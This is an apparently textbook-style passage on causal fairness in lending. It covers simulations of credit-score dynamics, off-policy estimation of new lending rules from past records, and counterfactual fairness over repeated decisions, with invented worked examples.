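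If the graph has no arrow A → Y, a profit-maximising bank would use a single threshold for everyone. When the arrow is present, a score of 650 can mean a different risk in each group, so the bank would want two thresholds. Liu and colleagues suggest that the score may mismeasure creditworthiness by different amounts in the two groups, in which case adjusting the scores would restore a single curve relating score to risk.

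### A credit bureau that raises low scores

The original model leaves out the credit bureau, which produces the credit score using its own policy. Creager and colleagues add the bureau by splitting the score into X, a person's underlying creditworthiness, and X̂, the reported score that the bureau computes from X and the bank uses. Repayment still depends on X. An analyst can then intervene on the bureau, the bank or both.

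In the experiment, the bureau raises every score below 600 to 600, regardless of group. The paper prints this rule as min(X, 600), which would cap scores at 600, but its description makes clear that the intended rule is a floor, max(X, 600).

The floor was a crude attempt to help minority applicants, who more often have low scores. But it made the protected group's average outcome worse when the bank's threshold for that group was below 600. With the floor, nobody has a reported score below 600, so any such threshold approves the entire group, including many people who are unlikely to repay. Those who repay gain 75 points and most of those who don't lose 150, so the floor helps any newly approved applicants whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank also loses money on those who don't repay. With a threshold of 600 or more, the floor has no effect because the bank still refuses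 everyone whose real score is too low, so a bank free to choose its threshold could cancel the bureau's policy.

The floor affected the bank's expected profit more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Creager and colleagues explain that parity is the stricter constraint and leads to more loans for people with raised scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bank approves 60 of 100 majority applicants, including 75% of the majority applicants who would repay. Of 100 minority applicants, 40 have real scores above 600, and 36 of them would repay. The other 60 have raised scores, and 4 of them would repay. Parity requires 60 minority loans, so at least 20 must go to people with raised scores. Equal opportunity requires loans to 75% of the 40 minority applicants who would repay, or 30 people, and the bank can find all 30 among those with real scores above 600.

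The ordering depends on the figures. If the bank's loans reached more than 90% of the majority applicants who would repay, equal opportunity would also require loans to people with raised scores. Creager and colleagues accept that credit bureaus are unlikely to adopt such a score floor, since their business depends on accurate scores. They use it to show that the effects of a lender's fairness policy can depend on what another institution does.

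### Several rounds with the wrong repayment curve

The second study extends the model over several rounds, with each new score feeding into the next application. Creager and colleagues ask how much worse an equal-opportunity policy performs if its designers are wrong about repayment. They replace the two group-specific repayment curves with one curve for everyone, P(Y | X). In the first test, the bank uses the single curve to set its thresholds, but people still repay according to the true curves. In the second, people also repay according to the single curve. Both tests are compared with a baseline that uses the correct curves throughout.

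Profit hardly moved, but the groups' score changes did, especially in the second test. Creager and colleagues plot the errors over eight rounds in a workshop version of the paper. The error in average profit peaks at roughly 0.014, compared with the profit of 1 from a repaid loan. The error in average score change reaches roughly 20 points, compared with the 75 points that a repaid loan adds.

Creager and colleagues found the stability of profit surprising, but simple arithmetic can account for part of it. Suppose 100 borrowers have the same score. Eighty belong to the larger group and repay at a rate of 85%, and 20 belong to the smaller group and repay at a rate of 65%. In total 81 repay. The bank gains 1 from each repayment and loses 4 on each default, so it earns 81 − 4 × 19 = 5. A single repayment curve for both groups gives everyone a rate of 81%. The errors for the two groups cancel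 in the total, so the calculated profit is still 5. But the smaller group's average score change goes from −3.75 to +32.25, so a policy that harms the group appears to help it. The larger group's change falls from +41.25 to +32.25.

A bank that checked its model only against its profits could therefore miss a serious error about a minority. The result also shows that the discrepancy between Liu and colleagues' theorems and their code matters, because using one curve for everyone amounts to deleting the arrow A → Y.

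### What a simulation can test

These experiments show what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, if repayment raises a score by 75 points, default lowers it by 150, and repayment rates follow the 2003 curves, demographic parity can lower the average score of the group it favours. This counterexample refutes the claim that equal approval rates always help a disadvantaged group, but it does not show that parity would harm borrowers at any actual bank. Simulating a million more applicants would reduce random error but provide no evidence that a default lowers a score by 150 points or that a refusal leaves it unchanged.

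Sensitivity analysis can identify which assumptions matter most, but only among those the analyst thinks to vary. Creager and colleagues changed the repayment function and kept the rest of the model, so they did not test, for example, what would happen if an unrecorded job loss affected both a person's score and their later repayments. *FairSense* (2025), which combines simulation with sensitivity analysis, warns that its results are only as valid as its model of the environment.

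### Simulation environments

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) approached the same lending problem differently, by building ML-fairness-gym, software in which an agent, such as a bank, acts repeatedly on an environment, such as a population of borrowers. The environment responds to each action and reveals part of its state to the agent. Srinivasan (2020), one of the software's developers, describes what happened over 100 steps of lending.

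The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would have. That group's average credit score fell further behind, but its members received many more loans. Whether they were better off depends on how one measures welfare, by credit scores or by access to credit, and the simulation cannot show which measure is right.

The second finding was that equal opportunity at every step need not produce equal opportunity overall. Suppose that in the first year a bank approves 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year 90%. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no disparity. But if group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, its overall approval rate is 80%. If group 0 has 300 and then 100, its rate is 60%.

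Such an environment contains much the same functions as a structural causal model, with one that generates applicants, another that determines who repays and a third that updates the scores. Creager and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. The gym makes it easy to study a bank that learns from its own loans, while the graph shows the assumptions and lets an analyst replace any function, including the bureau's. For pure simulation, the graph's advantage is modest. In WhyNot, for example, the bureau's scoring rule is a setting that a programmer could change without drawing a graph. A graph is more useful when the functions are unknown and researchers must estimate them from past decisions.

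The gym's developers did not present their environments as realistic. They cautioned that the best policy in a simulation may not be the best in the real world, according to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*.

### Lending simulations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these models. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) tests its algorithms in the lending environment of D'Amour and colleagues, which it calls commonly used, and adds a term for changes in people's qualifications unrelated to the bank. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a lending environment with only ten possible scores to study a bank that never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Such environments make algorithms easier to compare, but studies that reach the same conclusion in similar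 simulations are not independent evidence about lending.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) is the most direct descendant of the 2018 model. It uses the same 2003 credit data and a similar rule for updating scores, and examines whether a fairer policy that costs the bank money today might be better for both sides once borrowers return. A loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, the bank's break-even point, has an expected profit of zero. If repaying it raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, that second loan has an expected profit of 0.5. The bank can refuse a second loan after a default, so lending now is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round. If the bank had refused the first loan, the applicant would still be at 80% and the next loan would have an expected profit of zero.

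Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore raise profit in the next round. On the credit data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that when a policy gave fairness only a small weight, some fairer policy was at least as good after deployment for both the bank and fairness, and better for one of them. Their comparison covers only the population that returns, so it leaves out what the bank gave up in the first round.

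They also found that a bank's gain does not always benefit borrowers. If the bank measures its performance by how accurately it classifies applicants, it can benefit from defaults, because a borrower whose score has fallen sharply is easier to identify as a bad risk. Even the favourable result for profit assumes that a higher score comes with a real improvement in the ability to repay. If a repaid loan improved only the person's credit file, the second loan would be no safer than the first, and the bank's expected gain of 0.4 would disappear.

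## Estimating a new policy's effects from past decisions

A real lender rarely knows the functions that a simulation requires, but it has records of applicants, decisions and repayments under its old rule. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new rule would perform. Creager and colleagues argue that fairness research often depends on off-policy evaluation, because testing a new rule on real applicants can be unethical or unsafe. In the lending model, the bank can easily estimate its own past rule and its gain from a repaid loan, but the repayment function f_Y is much harder to estimate.

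### Outcomes missing for refused applicants

Lenders don't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives an example from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012, LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 loans that later ended in repayment or default. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of those loans, or 16%. If LendingClub had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

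Even the recorded features may not be comparable between issued loans and rejected applications. LendingClub's credit department may have reduced the amount of an issued loan, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested.

Missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. Suppose a bank checks equal opportunity using only the people whose repayment it observed. All of them received loans, so the approval rate among known repayers is 100% in both groups, whatever rule the bank uses. In the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, three fairness algorithms that measured disparity among accepted applicants ended with true equal-opportunity gaps between 0.30 and 0.41, similar to the 0.38 of an algorithm that only maximised profit. An algorithm that predicted the missing outcomes and allowed for errors in those predictions ended with a gap of 0.03.

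Retraining only on accepted people can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which everyone accepted has a good outcome, so retraining pushes the model to its most extreme permitted setting.

### Closing the back-door paths

The analyst has to learn about refused applicants from approved ones, and the causal graph shows when this is legitimate. In the lending graph, group A and score X both influence the decision T and the repayment outcome Y. Together, T and Y determine the bank's profit, u. Four back-door paths run from T to u:

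T ← X → Y → u
T ← A → Y → u
T ← X ← A → Y → u
T ← A → X → Y → u

Holding only X fixed leaves T ← A → Y → u open, and holding only A fixed leaves T ← X → Y → u open. Holding both fixed blocks all four back-door paths. Neither variable is a descendant of T, so {X, A} satisfies the back-door criterion. This means that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same score and group. If a bank deletes group membership from its files, it can match applicants only on score, and the two rates can then differ if both its old decisions and repayment depend on group.

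Let π(x, a) be 1 if the new rule lends to people in group a with score x, and 0 otherwise. A refusal earns nothing, so the new rule's average profit per applicant is

E[u | do(f_T → π)] = Σₓ,ₐ π(x, a) E[u | T=1, X=x, A=a] P(x, a)

The records contain everything on the right-hand side, as long as the bank made some loans to each kind of person the new rule would approve.

### Regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator

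Let m(x, a) be the average profit per loan at a given score and group, and e(x, a) the probability that the old rule approved such a person. There are three common estimators, each an average over all applicants:

Regression: π m
Inverse-probability weighting: π T u / e
Doubly robust: π [m + T(u − m) / e]

The regression estimator predicts a profit for everyone the new rule would approve. The weighting estimator uses actual profits, but weights each borrower by 1/e, where e is the probability that the bank approved them, so that borrowers also represent similar people the bank refused. The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression's prediction and adds a weighted average of the regression's errors on actual loans.

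An invented example uses 1,000 applicants from one group, with the earlier profit of 1 on a repaid loan and loss of 4 on a default:

| Score | Applicants | Loans | Repaid | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 540 | 486 | 0.50 |
| Low | 400 | 40 | 24 | −1.00 |

The bank is considering lending to everyone. This would lose an estimated 0.10 per applicant, even though its past loans earned 0.40 on average. Regression gives 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × (−1.00) = −0.10. Weighting, which counts each high-score loan 1/0.9 times and each low-score loan ten times, gives the same estimate.

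Now suppose the analyst's profit model ignores the score and predicts 0.40 for every loan. High-score loans earned 0.10 more than this and low-score loans 1.40 less, so the doubly robust estimate is

0.40 + (540 × 0.10 / 0.9 − 40 × 1.40 / 0.1) / 1,000 = −0.10

The correction exactly offsets the bad prediction. The analyst could instead make a mistake about approvals, by assuming that everyone had the same 58% chance of a loan:

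| Estimator | Both models right | Profit model wrong | Approval model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Weighting | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

The algebra explains this pattern. If m̂ and ê are the analyst's models of m and e, the doubly robust estimator's average error for a given kind of applicant is

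(e/ê − 1)(m − m̂)

This product is zero if either model is right, and usually small if both are nearly right.

### Overlap and the number of useful loans

Overlap is the condition that every kind of person had some chance of receiving each decision in the data. To evaluate a particular new rule, the bank needs only to have made some past loans to each kind of person the rule would approve, which is a weaker condition. If the bank used a strict threshold of 620, it can use its records to estimate what would happen with a threshold of 650 but not with one of 580. A regression would still produce a figure for 580 by extending its curve to scores at which the bank never lent.

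Limited overlap makes estimates imprecise. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making*, derive intervals that are valid at any sample size when the back-door criterion holds. For the 1,000 applicants in the example, the estimated repayment rate under universal lending is 78%, and their formula gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 41 percentage points. The 40 low-score loans account for 24 of those points. The interval is wide partly because the formula requires no assumption about the shape of the data.

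The interval widens to plus or minus 56 points if the bank used earlier results to make its decisions, as a lender that learns from defaults would. Vovk and Wang still assume that applicants' features do not depend on past decisions, so their intervals do not apply to returning borrowers whose scores have been changed by the bank's loans.

### The 2020 experiment

Creager and colleagues compared regression with the doubly robust estimator on simulated records from the lending model. They generated 13 datasets of 10,000 applicants each, using 11 for training, one for validation and one for testing. The historical bank was meant to represent a profit maximiser and used a score threshold of 620 for both groups. Because a strict threshold violates overlap, they flipped each decision with probability 0.1, so about a tenth of applicants below the threshold received loans and a tenth of those above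 it did not.

Creager and colleagues modelled both approval and repayment with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a yes-or-no outcome. They then estimated the bank's profit for thresholds from 300 to 845 in steps of five. The doubly robust estimator had a lower error than regression for both groups across the range. Regression's error was largest at low thresholds, which they attribute to having few past loans to people with low scores. In the workshop version, the vertical axes of the error plots run to 0.5 for group 0 and 0.25 for group 1, where a repaid loan earns a profit of 1.

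The second part of the experiment used the estimates to choose a policy. The objective was the bank's profit minus λ times the equal-opportunity gap, with λ ranging from 0 to 0.9. The gap is hard to estimate because it concerns everyone who would repay, including people the bank refused. Creager and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate each group's approval rate among people who would repay. They multiplied the group's overall approval rate by the repayment rate among its approved applicants, then divided by the share of the whole group that would repay.

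In the table's example, a rule that approves only high scorers approves 60% of applicants, and 90% of those approved repay. Since 78% of all applicants would repay, the rule approves 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.78 = 69% of the people who would repay. Creager and colleagues estimated the share of all applicants who would repay by evaluating ten policies that lend at random, since random borrowers are representative of all applicants.

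They searched every pair of group thresholds for the best estimated objective on the validation data, then scored the selected pairs on the test data using the simulator's true repayment outcomes. The doubly robust estimator led to better policies.

### Did causal reasoning make the difference?

Creager and colleagues call regression "a natural baseline in the absence of causal reasoning" and credit the improvement to causal reasoning. Whether they are right depends on which records the regression used. Their formula regresses profit on score and group in the observed data, without restricting the data to approved loans. If the regression counted refusals as zero profits, it would have estimated e × m instead of m. In the worked example, the apparent loss on a low-score loan would shrink from 1.00 to 0.10, and lending to everyone would seem to earn 0.23 per applicant. That would be a causal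 error, because it mistakes what happened under the old rule for what would happen if everyone received a loan.

The paper doesn't explicitly state that the regression used only approved loans, but its details suggest that it did. A logistic regression needs a yes-or-no outcome, and a refused applicant has neither repaid nor defaulted. The explanation for the errors at low thresholds also makes sense only if refusals were left out, since the records contain many low-scoring applicants but few low-scoring borrowers.

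On that reading, both estimators adjust for {X, A} and rest on the same causal assumption. With enough loans and a curve of the right shape, regression would also reach the right answer. The doubly robust estimator has an advantage when the curve is badly shaped, because it corrects the curve using the few low-score loans, each with a large weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the estimator is robust to a poor statistical model, but weak evidence for the value of causal reasoning. A better test of causal reasoning would compare adjusting for {X, A} with adjusting for a mistaken choice of variables, such as one that included the score after the loan.

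The theoretical guarantee also does not fully explain the result. The true approval probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a score of 620, and a smooth logistic curve cannot match that jump exactly. Both models were probably somewhat wrong, so the estimator's success depended on the product of their errors being small.

In another discrepancy in the printed formulas, the regression formula averages over the people the new rule would approve, while the doubly robust formula averages over all applicants. This cannot explain the regression's largest errors, because they occur at the lowest thresholds, where the new rule approves almost everyone and the two averages cover nearly the same people.

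### The g-formula for a sequence of decisions

The 2020 estimator covers a single round of lending. Ordinary adjustment fails when there are several rounds. Next year's score is an effect of this year's loan, so the analyst should not adjust for it, but leaving it out would confound the estimated effect of next year's decision.

The g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986, avoids this by working one round at a time. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, state it for a sequence of decision rules on a causal graph: keep the probability of every other variable given its causes, and set each decision to what the new rule would choose. For two rounds of the Fair-MDP in group a, this gives

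E[X₂ | do(f_T → π), A=a] = Σ P(x₀ | a) P(x₁ | x₀, T₀=π(x₀, a), a) E[X₂ | x₁, T₁=π(x₁, a), a]

where the sum runs over all values of x₀ and x₁. If older scores or decisions also have direct effects, each probability must depend on the whole recorded history.

Suppose that in the worked example a repaid loan leads to a high score the next year, a default leads to a low one, and a refusal leaves the score unchanged. If the bank lends to everyone, 78% have high scores after one year and 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.6 = 83.4% after two. The calculation combines separate one-year transitions, so it works even if nobody in the records received two loans.

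*Smooth Multi-Policy Causal Effect Estimation in Longitudinal Settings* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the formula with a series of regressions, starting from the last round. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from the last decision and the history before it, then uses it to predict the outcome if the new rule had made that decision. This prediction becomes the outcome for a regression one round earlier, and so on back to the first round.

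### Why weights fail over long horizons

Weighting also extends to several rounds, but a person's weight is then the product of one ratio per round. Each ratio is the probability that the new rule would make the observed decision, divided by the probability that the old rule would make it. If the old rule was a coin toss and the new one always lends, only one person in 1,024 receives ten loans in ten rounds, and that person's weight is 1,024. Everyone else has a weight of zero, so an estimate from 10,000 people uses the outcomes of only about ten.

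*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calculates the exact variance of the weights in a small simulated environment. The variance rises from 2.8 after four steps to 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. When the same variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated histories, the estimate was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance can only grow. The histories responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample. A lender could therefore get a small standard error for a worthless estimate.

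One remedy is to weight states instead of histories. In the worked example, 57% of people have high scores after a year under the old rule, and 78% would under universal lending. In the second round, the analyst can weight each high scorer by 0.78/0.57 = 1.37 and each low scorer by 0.22/0.43 = 0.51, regardless of how they reached that score, and then multiply by the ratio for the current decision only. According to *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), the variance of this kind of estimator grows at most with the square of the number of steps, provided that the ratios are known and bounded.

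State weighting requires the Markov property, which holds within each group in the Fair-MDP. If an unrecorded factor such as a chronic illness persists from round to round, state weighting reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it.

Another remedy is a sequential version of the doubly robust estimator. Let Qₖ(x, t) be the predicted final score of someone who has score x in round k, receives decision t and then follows the new rule. Let wₖ be that round's probability ratio. Starting from the observed final score V_K = X_K, the analyst works backwards:

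Vₖ = Qₖ(Xₖ, π) + wₖ (Vₖ₊₁ − Qₖ(Xₖ, Tₖ))

The estimate is the average of V₀. Rawat explains that the weights now multiply only the prediction's errors, so an accurate prediction reduces the variance. However, the estimate still contains products of weights. Chen and colleagues note that the two models' required accuracy is harder to achieve over longer horizons, because errors pass backwards from one regression to the next.

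They also identify a problem in comparing similar policies, such as two lending rules whose thresholds differ by ten points. Analysts usually fit a separate model for each policy. If those models are flexible and start from random settings, even two identical policies can appear to have different effects. The proposed method shares one model across policies, which substantially reduced errors on partly simulated hospital data.

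Measuring the remaining uncertainty is still difficult. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped. Its contribution applies to systems with a finite number of states and a fixed number of rounds.

### A loan officer who knows more than the file

All these estimators assume that the records contain every common cause of the decision and the outcome. Suppose that loan officers approved 40 of the 400 low scorers after learning that these applicants had new jobs, which nobody recorded. Those 40 repaid 60% of the time, but the other 360 would have repaid only 40% of the time. Universal lending would then lose 0.46 per applicant, but regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator would all still estimate a loss of 0.10. In the graph, the job is a hidden confounder W with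 the path T ← W → Y, which no set of recorded variables blocks.

An analyst can instead assume a limit on hidden confounding and calculate bounds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how far default rates can differ between people with and without loans who have the same recorded features. If refused applicants in the example are between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, universal lending loses between 0.10 and 0.475 per applicant, so the bank still knows that the policy would lose money, but not exactly how much.

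Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to loans. Applicants can also introduce hidden confounding here, for example by turning down the bank's offer after finding a better one elsewhere. Among funded applications, a standard risk score's mean squared error was 24% larger for people below the median income than for those above it. This disparity would persist among all applicants unless unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Judging whether a ratio of 1.69 is plausible requires knowledge of the bank's business that the data do not provide. The conclusion also depends on the measure of accuracy, because the score ranked applicants by risk about equally well in both income groups.

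Bounds can also guide the choice of policy. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the rule with the best worst-case result, given a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit differences in outcomes, because it may be hard to assess what influenced the past choices of judges, doctors or managers.

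Hidden confounding does more damage when decisions are repeated, because the errors multiply. If unrecorded information could make each round's approval probability wrong by a factor of 1.5, a person's weight in the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 58 after ten rounds. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds for a sequence of decisions, assuming that confounding acts only within a single round. This assumption might hold for an officer's passing impression of an applicant, but not for an illness that affects every application for years. The paper leaves confidence intervals for its bounds to future work.

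### When the long-run effect on each group is identified

For a new lending rule, the quantity of interest is E[X_K | do(f_T → π), A=a], the average final score in group a. The records and the graph identify it if four conditions hold:

- At every round, the recorded history and group membership include all common causes of the decision and later scores.
- Every decision the new rule would make had some chance of occurring under the old rule, for every history that could arise under the new one.
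- A given sequence of decisions leads to the same scores whichever rule produced it, and one person's loan does not affect another's score.
- The records follow everyone to the end, including refused applicants, or any losses are unrelated to later scores once the analyst accounts for the recorded history.

These conditions do not include the Markov property, which makes estimates more precise but is not needed for the g-formula if the analyst uses full histories. They also do not require a definition of what changing a person's group would mean, because the intervention changes only the lending rule.

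Overlap becomes harder to satisfy with each round. A rule that keeps lending to low scorers will give new loans to people with several recent defaults, a combination that a cautious bank's records may not contain. Overlap must also hold within each group. If a bank approved some low scorers in group 1 but none in group 0, its records identify the effect of lending to low scorers only for group 1. A regression fitted to both groups would still give an estimate for group 0, based on how low scorers in group 1 repaid, but the bank could not check that estimate against its records.

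## Counterfactual fairness for one person over time

Estimates of a lending rule's average effects do not answer a more personal question that a refused applicant may have: would the lender have approved her if she had belonged to the other group? Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this question into a fairness criterion. Let T(a′) be the decision a person would receive if their group were a′ and their noise terms stayed the same. A rule is counterfactually fair if, for someone in group a with features x,

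P(T(a′) = t | X = x, A = a) = P(T(a) = t | X = x, A = a)

for every decision t and every possible group a′. If the rule leaves nothing to chance and the record reveals the person's noise terms exactly, she must receive the same decision in both worlds.

The comparison holds her noise terms fixed but lets her features change. If being in group 1 would have raised her credit score, the criterion compares her actual decision with the one she would have received at the higher score. Kusner and colleagues stress that this differs from comparing her with a member of group 1 who has the same score today.

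The analyst makes the comparison with the counterfactual procedure from the earlier loan example, but changes the person's group instead of the loan decision. The analyst infers the person's noise terms from the records, changes A in the model, and recomputes the person's features and the decision. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction. As before, this requires knowing the model's functions.

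Removing the sensitive attribute from the data does not guarantee counterfactual fairness and can even cause unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer uses only the colour of the car, it overcharges that group. In a simple linear version, a person's taste for red cars equals A + U, where A is group membership and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that knows both the taste and the group can subtract A and price on U alone, which is counterfactually fair.

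Any rule that uses only variables unaffected by A is counterfactually fair. In the Fair-MDP, however, A has an arrow into every score and every decision, so no recorded variable qualifies. To build such a rule, a lender would have to reconstruct the noise terms.

The criterion also conflicts with equal opportunity. Suppose prejudiced employers make it harder for members of one group to find work, and some of them default as a result. Equal opportunity allows a lender to use a perfect predictor of repayment, but counterfactual fairness rules it out, because some people who default would have repaid had they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it keeps the effects of a past injustice out of the decision. But the lender may then have to approve someone who will default, and a default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal.

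### Two rounds of lending

In an invented example with two rounds, mean starting scores are 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and scores follow these equations:

X₀ = 50 + 10A + U₀
X₁ = 0.8X₀ + 10T₀ + 4A + U₁

A loan (T₀ = 1) adds 10 points to the next score, and membership of group 1 adds 4. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 60.

An applicant in group 0 starts with a score of 55. The lender refuses her, and her next score is 47. Her starting score was 5 points above her group's mean, so U₀ = 5. The model predicts a next score of 0.8 × 55 = 44 after a refusal, so U₁ = 47 − 44 = 3.

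With the same noise terms, she would have started at 65 in group 1. There are two ways to continue from there, because the lender would have given her a loan at 65:

| | Actual world, group 0 | Group 1, refusal fixed | Group 1, decision free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| First decision | Refusal | Refusal | Loan |
| Next score | 47 | 59 | 69 |

The first decision is unfair by this criterion because the lender refuses her at 55 and would have approved her at 65. Whether the second is also unfair depends on the column. If the lender keeps the threshold at 60, it refuses her at 47 and would also refuse her at 59, but would approve her at 69.

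### Why the past decisions stay fixed

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, keep past decisions fixed. Their model has the structure of the Fair-MDP, with a separate reward in each round. They require each decision to have the same distribution whatever the person's group, given her noise terms and the decisions she has actually received so far.

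They argue that without this restriction, whether a new policy counts as fair would depend on the old policy, which the lender no longer uses. Suppose the lender's threshold in the first round had been 70 instead of 60. The applicant's record would be the same: a score of 55, a refusal and a score of 47. But the lender would also have refused her in group 1, since 65 is below 70, and her counterfactual score in the second round would be 59 instead of 69. A new threshold of 60 would therefore treat her fairly if the old threshold had been 70 and unfairly if it had been 60.

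Fixing the refusal does not make the threshold rule counterfactually fair in general, because the definition covers every possible history. If this applicant's second noise term had been 8 instead of 3, her score would have been 52 in group 0 and 64 in group 1, and the lender would have refused her only in group 0.

However, this restriction can hide earlier unfairness. The lender's first refusal was unfair and made the applicant lose 10 points, but in the second round this loss counts as part of her history. Wang and colleagues accept this because past decisions cannot be undone and their definition concerns only decisions from the present round onwards. An auditor would need to examine the first round separately to find the original unfairness.

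They also offer a stricter variant, in which the decision must be the same for every possible group and every possible sequence of past decisions. The applicant could have reached the second round with any of four scores:

| | Refused in round one | Loan in round one |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 47 | 57 |
| Group 1 | 59 | 69 |

A strictly fair rule treats her the same in all four cases, so an earlier refusal cannot count against her. But the lender must also ignore any real benefit from an earlier loan. In medicine, the equivalent would be choosing this week's treatment without considering the patient's previous treatments. Wang and colleagues note that the best strictly fair rule achieves a lower reward because it discards this information.

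### Rules that use every counterfactual score

A lender can satisfy the ordinary version by using a person's scores in all the possible groups. In the second round, with the refusal held fixed, the applicant's scores are 47 in group 0 and 59 in group 1, which gives the pair (47, 59). If she had been born into group 1, her actual score would be 59 and her counterfactual score 47, but the pair would still be (47, 59). A rule that uses only the pair therefore treats her the same in either case. Wang and colleagues prove that any rule is counterfactually fair if its only inputs are the actual past decisions about the person and the full sets of counterfactual states and rewards up to the present.

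For example, a lender could approve everyone whose group-1 score is at least 60. The gap between a person's two scores is 10 points in the first round, 0.8 × 10 + 4 = 12 in the second and 13.6 in the third, and it approaches 20. For people in group 0, the threshold on the recorded score is therefore 50, then 48, then 46.4, approaching 40. A fixed bonus of 10 points for group 0 would be too small from the second round onwards. The lender has to know each applicant's group to apply the rule.

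The rule is stationary, meaning that it applies the same function to the current state in every round, even though its thresholds on recorded scores change. Wang and colleagues prove that if the dynamics do not change over time, some stationary rule performs at least as well as any rule in their fair class that uses the whole history. They measure performance by expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A lender can therefore use data pooled from all rounds to search for one function of the current counterfactual scores, instead of searching for a different function of a growing history in each round.

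The best fair rule may still be less profitable than the best unrestricted one. If the same loan is more profitable in one group than in the other, only an unrestricted lender can exploit the difference.

In practice, the lender observes only one score in each pair and has to estimate the other. Wang and colleagues do this under the assumption that noise is additive, meaning that it adds the same number of points whatever the person's group, score and past decisions. The lender first fits a model μ that predicts the average next score from the current score, the decision and the group. For a person in group a, the estimated score in group a′ is then

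X̂ₖ₊₁(a′) = Xₖ₊₁ − μ(Xₖ, Tₖ, a) + μ(X̂ₖ(a′), Tₖ, a′)

The first two terms recover the person's noise, and the third is the prediction for the other group. For the applicant, μ predicts 44 in group 0 and 0.8 × 65 + 4 = 56 in group 1, so her estimated score in group 1 is 47 − 44 + 56 = 59.

The formula uses the previous counterfactual score, so the lender has to work forwards from the first round. The lender could not just adjust each round's scores by the current gap between the group averages, because by the second round that gap partly reflects the larger number of loans group 1 received, which the definition holds fixed.

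The same procedure estimates each person's rewards in every group, and the algorithm averages these, weighting each group by its share of the population. Fairness does not require this second adjustment, but it lets the lender find the fair rule with the highest reward. Any standard algorithm that learns decision rules from stored data can then use the processed records. When applying the finished rule, the lender must also store each person's latest counterfactual scores, because the next estimate depends on them.

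Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulations with between 100 and 2,000 people and ten rounds of decisions. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. The method's unfairness fell as the number of people grew. Rules that merely left out the sensitive attribute remained highly unfair, and more so when the attribute had a larger effect on the state. The rule with access to all the information earned the highest reward.

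### Matching percentiles

Additive noise is a strong assumption. In the lending example, suppose that scores after a refusal vary twice as much in group 1, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 6, perhaps because its members have less stable incomes. The applicant's score of 47 was 3 points above the prediction, or half a standard deviation. In group 1, half a standard deviation is 6 points, which added to the prediction of 56 would give her a score of 62. The additive method would still estimate 59, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

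*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) matches percentiles instead. If the noise follows a bell curve, the applicant did better than 69% of people in group 0 who had the same starting score and the same decision. The method therefore gives her a score of 62, the 69th percentile among people in group 1 who started at 65 and were refused.

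The method is valid if each score depends on a single noise term and always rises with it. A person's percentile among comparable people is then the percentile of her noise term, which stays the same when her group is changed. This condition is weaker than additivity, but it is still a substantial assumption about noise that nobody can observe. When noise is additive, the two methods agree apart from estimation error.

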